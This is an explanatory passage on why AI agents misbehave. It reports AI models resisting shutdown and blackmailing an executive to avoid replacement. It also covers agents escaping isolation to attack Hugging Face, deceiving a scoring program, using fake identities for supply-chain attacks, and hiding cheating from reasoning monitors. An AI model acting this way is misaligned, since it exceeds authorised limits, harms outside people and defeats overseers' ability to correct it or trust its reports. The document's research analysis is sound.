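| A habit from training | It continues | It changes little, unless training rewarded obeying similar rules | It depends on how closely the setting resembles training |
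| Unclear instructions | It stops | It stops | It changes little |
| Imitation of a story | It depends on whether the plot still fits | It changes with dramatic details, even irrelevant ones | It may continue or even increase |

Several explanations can be true at once. For example, unclear instructions can explain why a rule failed to stop an agent, but something else has to explain why the agent tried to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

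### The shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to comply.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated why in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their version, a model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through would waste its work. They counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, from 1,000 runs of each version, were:

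| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% overstates how common resistance was, because many of the other runs involved nothing worse than submitting early or saving results. The last two rows are more informative. A strong motive to stay in operation should have made the model resist both when it faced being wiped and when it had finished its work. It did not resist in either case, and neither did o3 or o4-mini in 500 runs of each version. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress.

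These results don't rule out a weak or rare motive to survive. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, researchers would see 1,000 compliant runs in a row about 5% of the time. Gemini may also have doubted that the threat was real. In the runs where it didn't comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle 33% of the time without the advance instruction and 89% of the time with it. A model that doesn't expect to be wiped has no reason to resist, so its lack of concern about being wiped is weaker evidence that it has no motive to survive.

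Palisade had also tested clearer instructions in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The strongest version said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found it less effective than theirs. One difference is that they also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, which spelled out what complying meant.

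Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to complete a simple task. Models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. None of the simpler explanations predicts this, because moving the instruction doesn't change its meaning or what the model stands to lose. The difference may come from how training taught the models to handle different parts of a prompt.

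The models also differed greatly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It adds that resistance in some situations falls far short of resistance that would lead to catastrophe.

Palisade's researchers and Nanda disagree less than their publications suggest. Palisade's researchers say they never attributed the behaviour to a general motive to survive, and both sides accept that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one participant argued that the theory of instrumental goals predicts exactly this. On this view, clear instructions worked because the model prioritized following them, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Someone replied that there was evidence only of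 a model resisting shutdown because it would stop the current task, and not of one that had learned to preserve itself whatever it was doing.

That is probably the right reading, and it makes these models like Russell's coffee robot, which has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the cup. But unclear instructions don't explain some cases well. Few people would be confused by a request to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished. A model that resisted after reading that request more likely understood it but gave it too little weight.

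### Threatened agents and ordinary offices

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in situations that gave them more reason to misbehave. In the best-known one, a model managed a fictional company's email. It read emails showing that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs.

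To test what caused the blackmail, the researchers separately varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new strategy and whether the model was threatened with replacement. Blackmail almost disappeared when neither condition was present. In a related scenario, a goal conflict alone was enough for models to leak confidential documents. Some models also misbehaved when threatened only with replacement by a newer model that would pursue the same goal.

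Over-persistence explains this last result poorly, because the successor could have finished the job. A motive to stay in operation would explain it, but so would imitation of fiction, since the scenario's affair, deadline and single piece of compromising information are what a thriller writer would give a character with few options. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it, which fits either explanation.

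Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This difference doesn't prove that the model really intended the blackmail. The researchers didn't control which belief the model expressed in each run, so something else could have caused both the belief and the blackmail. A model playing a character would also tend to describe the plot as real, since characters rarely know they are in a story.

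In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful choices in less dramatic settings. They tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios, generated by language models, that contained no malicious request, attack or broken software. In one example, an agent summarises patient records for a hospital. An ambulance is on its way, and a doctor is pressing a nurse for the next summary. The agent proposes sending the records to an outside service because that would be faster.

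Chen and colleagues found risky choices across models and attribute them to "intrinsic" misalignment, which comes from the agent's own decision process. This need not involve a private motive, since the hospital agent was apparently only trying to do its job quickly and gave too little weight to the patients' privacy. Changing the agent's persona or whether the scenario appeared real strongly affected the results, while technical settings such as the randomness of the output had little effect. We would expect this sensitivity to persona and realism if the agents were imitating, though a person might also act differently in a drill. Another language model judged most of the behaviour, and people checked some of its verdicts.

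Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve one another, and did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. A motive to survive can't directly explain why a model would protect a different model. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

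### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program using one specified weakness and prove its success by retrieving a hidden code. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

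METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why agents exceeded their instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, where they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that the trouble usually started with agents that had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which they didn't intend. Agents that suspected their task was impossible looked for another way to pass.

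Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained a code. OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have submitted their codes and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scoring there.

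The agents' mistake helps to show what they wanted. If they had simply been in the habit of submitting anything that looked like the answer, they would have submitted the codes. They held back because they expected the codes to be worthless, so their behaviour depended on the result they expected, as goal-directed action does. But they wanted a passing score, while the people running the test wanted to measure what the agents could do.

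METR used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents expressed during the busiest hour for joining the attack:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
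| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The main reason was understanding the scoring for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30, though METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. The third row resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, but the resources were mostly useful for the scoring problem.

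Unclear instructions explain very little of this behaviour. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified weakness. METR found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended, and it saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

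A motive to survive fits the evidence even less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, because the results might help others. Most of these volunteers were near the end of their budgets or believed that the scoring program would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But one with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Another withdrew from an experiment because the risk to its own task seemed too great.

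An agent's persistence at its own task doesn't fully explain such sacrifices. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers" and shared discoveries even when they had nothing to gain. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been collaborating out of habit where nobody wanted them to. They may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

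Ethical concerns had some influence on the agents, but rarely enough to stop them. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered reporting the activity to a human, and none did.

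One agent, which had organised much of the earlier work, behaved much as the rats did when their food was devalued. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the programs in the test. When the agents it had assigned to look for a connection found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its run ended shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced it. Until someone checks, a habit learned in training remains a possible cause of the agents' persistence. If training rewarded agents for passing broken tests by any available means, it could have taught them to prioritise passing over following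 the rules.

### Security tests with and without clear limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

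AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete the exercise. In several runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. But an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. According to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

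AISI then recreated the problem in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the September results. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the exercise, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Completing an attack requires ability as well as willingness, so these figures alone don't show that Astra was more strongly motivated. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often, whether or not it completed an attack.

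When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs before a rewording of this kind and in 2 of 500 afterwards. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, also gives a rate of up to 12% when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. The 29.2% rate of completed out-of-scope attacks must come from different conditions, because agents can't complete such attacks more often than they go out of scope. If MindStudio's figures are right, clearer wording prevented about 97% of the violations, so unclear instructions were a large part of the cause in this test.

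The remaining cases need another explanation, and so does how Astra handled the uncertainty. It often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra may have been looking for an excuse, as an employee who did this would seem to be, or training may have rewarded it for asking without teaching it to wait for a proper answer.

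OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both this and AISI's results could be accurate, because the tests differed. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation, finds the improvement suspicious. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he said that a fall to almost zero in several specific misbehaviours suggests that OpenAI had suppressed particular problems without removing the underlying drives. A model trained in this way would behave well in familiar tests and badly in new ones. OpenAI later cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and reporting its work accurately.

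AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September results. A model may act with less restraint if it recognizes that nobody will get hurt, but it may behave better than usual if it suspects a test. In the July incident, the agents were using the real internet, but AISI couldn't establish when they recognized this.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

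Most of these explanations rely on the reasoning that models write before they act. The Hugging Face agents often seemed uninterested in disguising theirs, even when they were writing about deceiving the scoring program or considering faking the record of their actions. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their written reasoning. A model has less reason to hide incriminating thoughts if training doesn't penalise it for them.

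But a model can also misbehave without writing anything about it. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in evaluations tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning, and that models didn't reliably admit it when asked. So the lack of a stated motive is poor evidence that a model had none. Newer models may be harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that Astra can avoid incriminating itself.

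The reason an agent gives for an action may not be what caused it. According to Eastern Eye, Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Those reasons may have decided the matter, or they may have been excuses for something Astra would have done anyway, much as people often find respectable reasons for what they already want to do.

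When there is too much reasoning for researchers to read, they may use a model to analyse it, but that model may not describe it accurately. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it deliberately.

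Written reasoning is most useful when it leads to a prediction that researchers can test. Gemini wrote that it was avoiding shutdown to finish its maths problems, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda let it finish first, and it stopped avoiding shutdown. Researchers could test the Hugging Face agents' stated motive in a similar way. OpenAI has deactivated the main model, but they could put GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with an impossible task and a code that it believes the scoring program will reject, then give half the agents convincing evidence that the program checks only the code. An agent given this evidence should submit the code and stop if it wanted a passing score. If it went on breaking into other systems, it would have some other motive or be following a habit, even if it had written that it wanted to pass.
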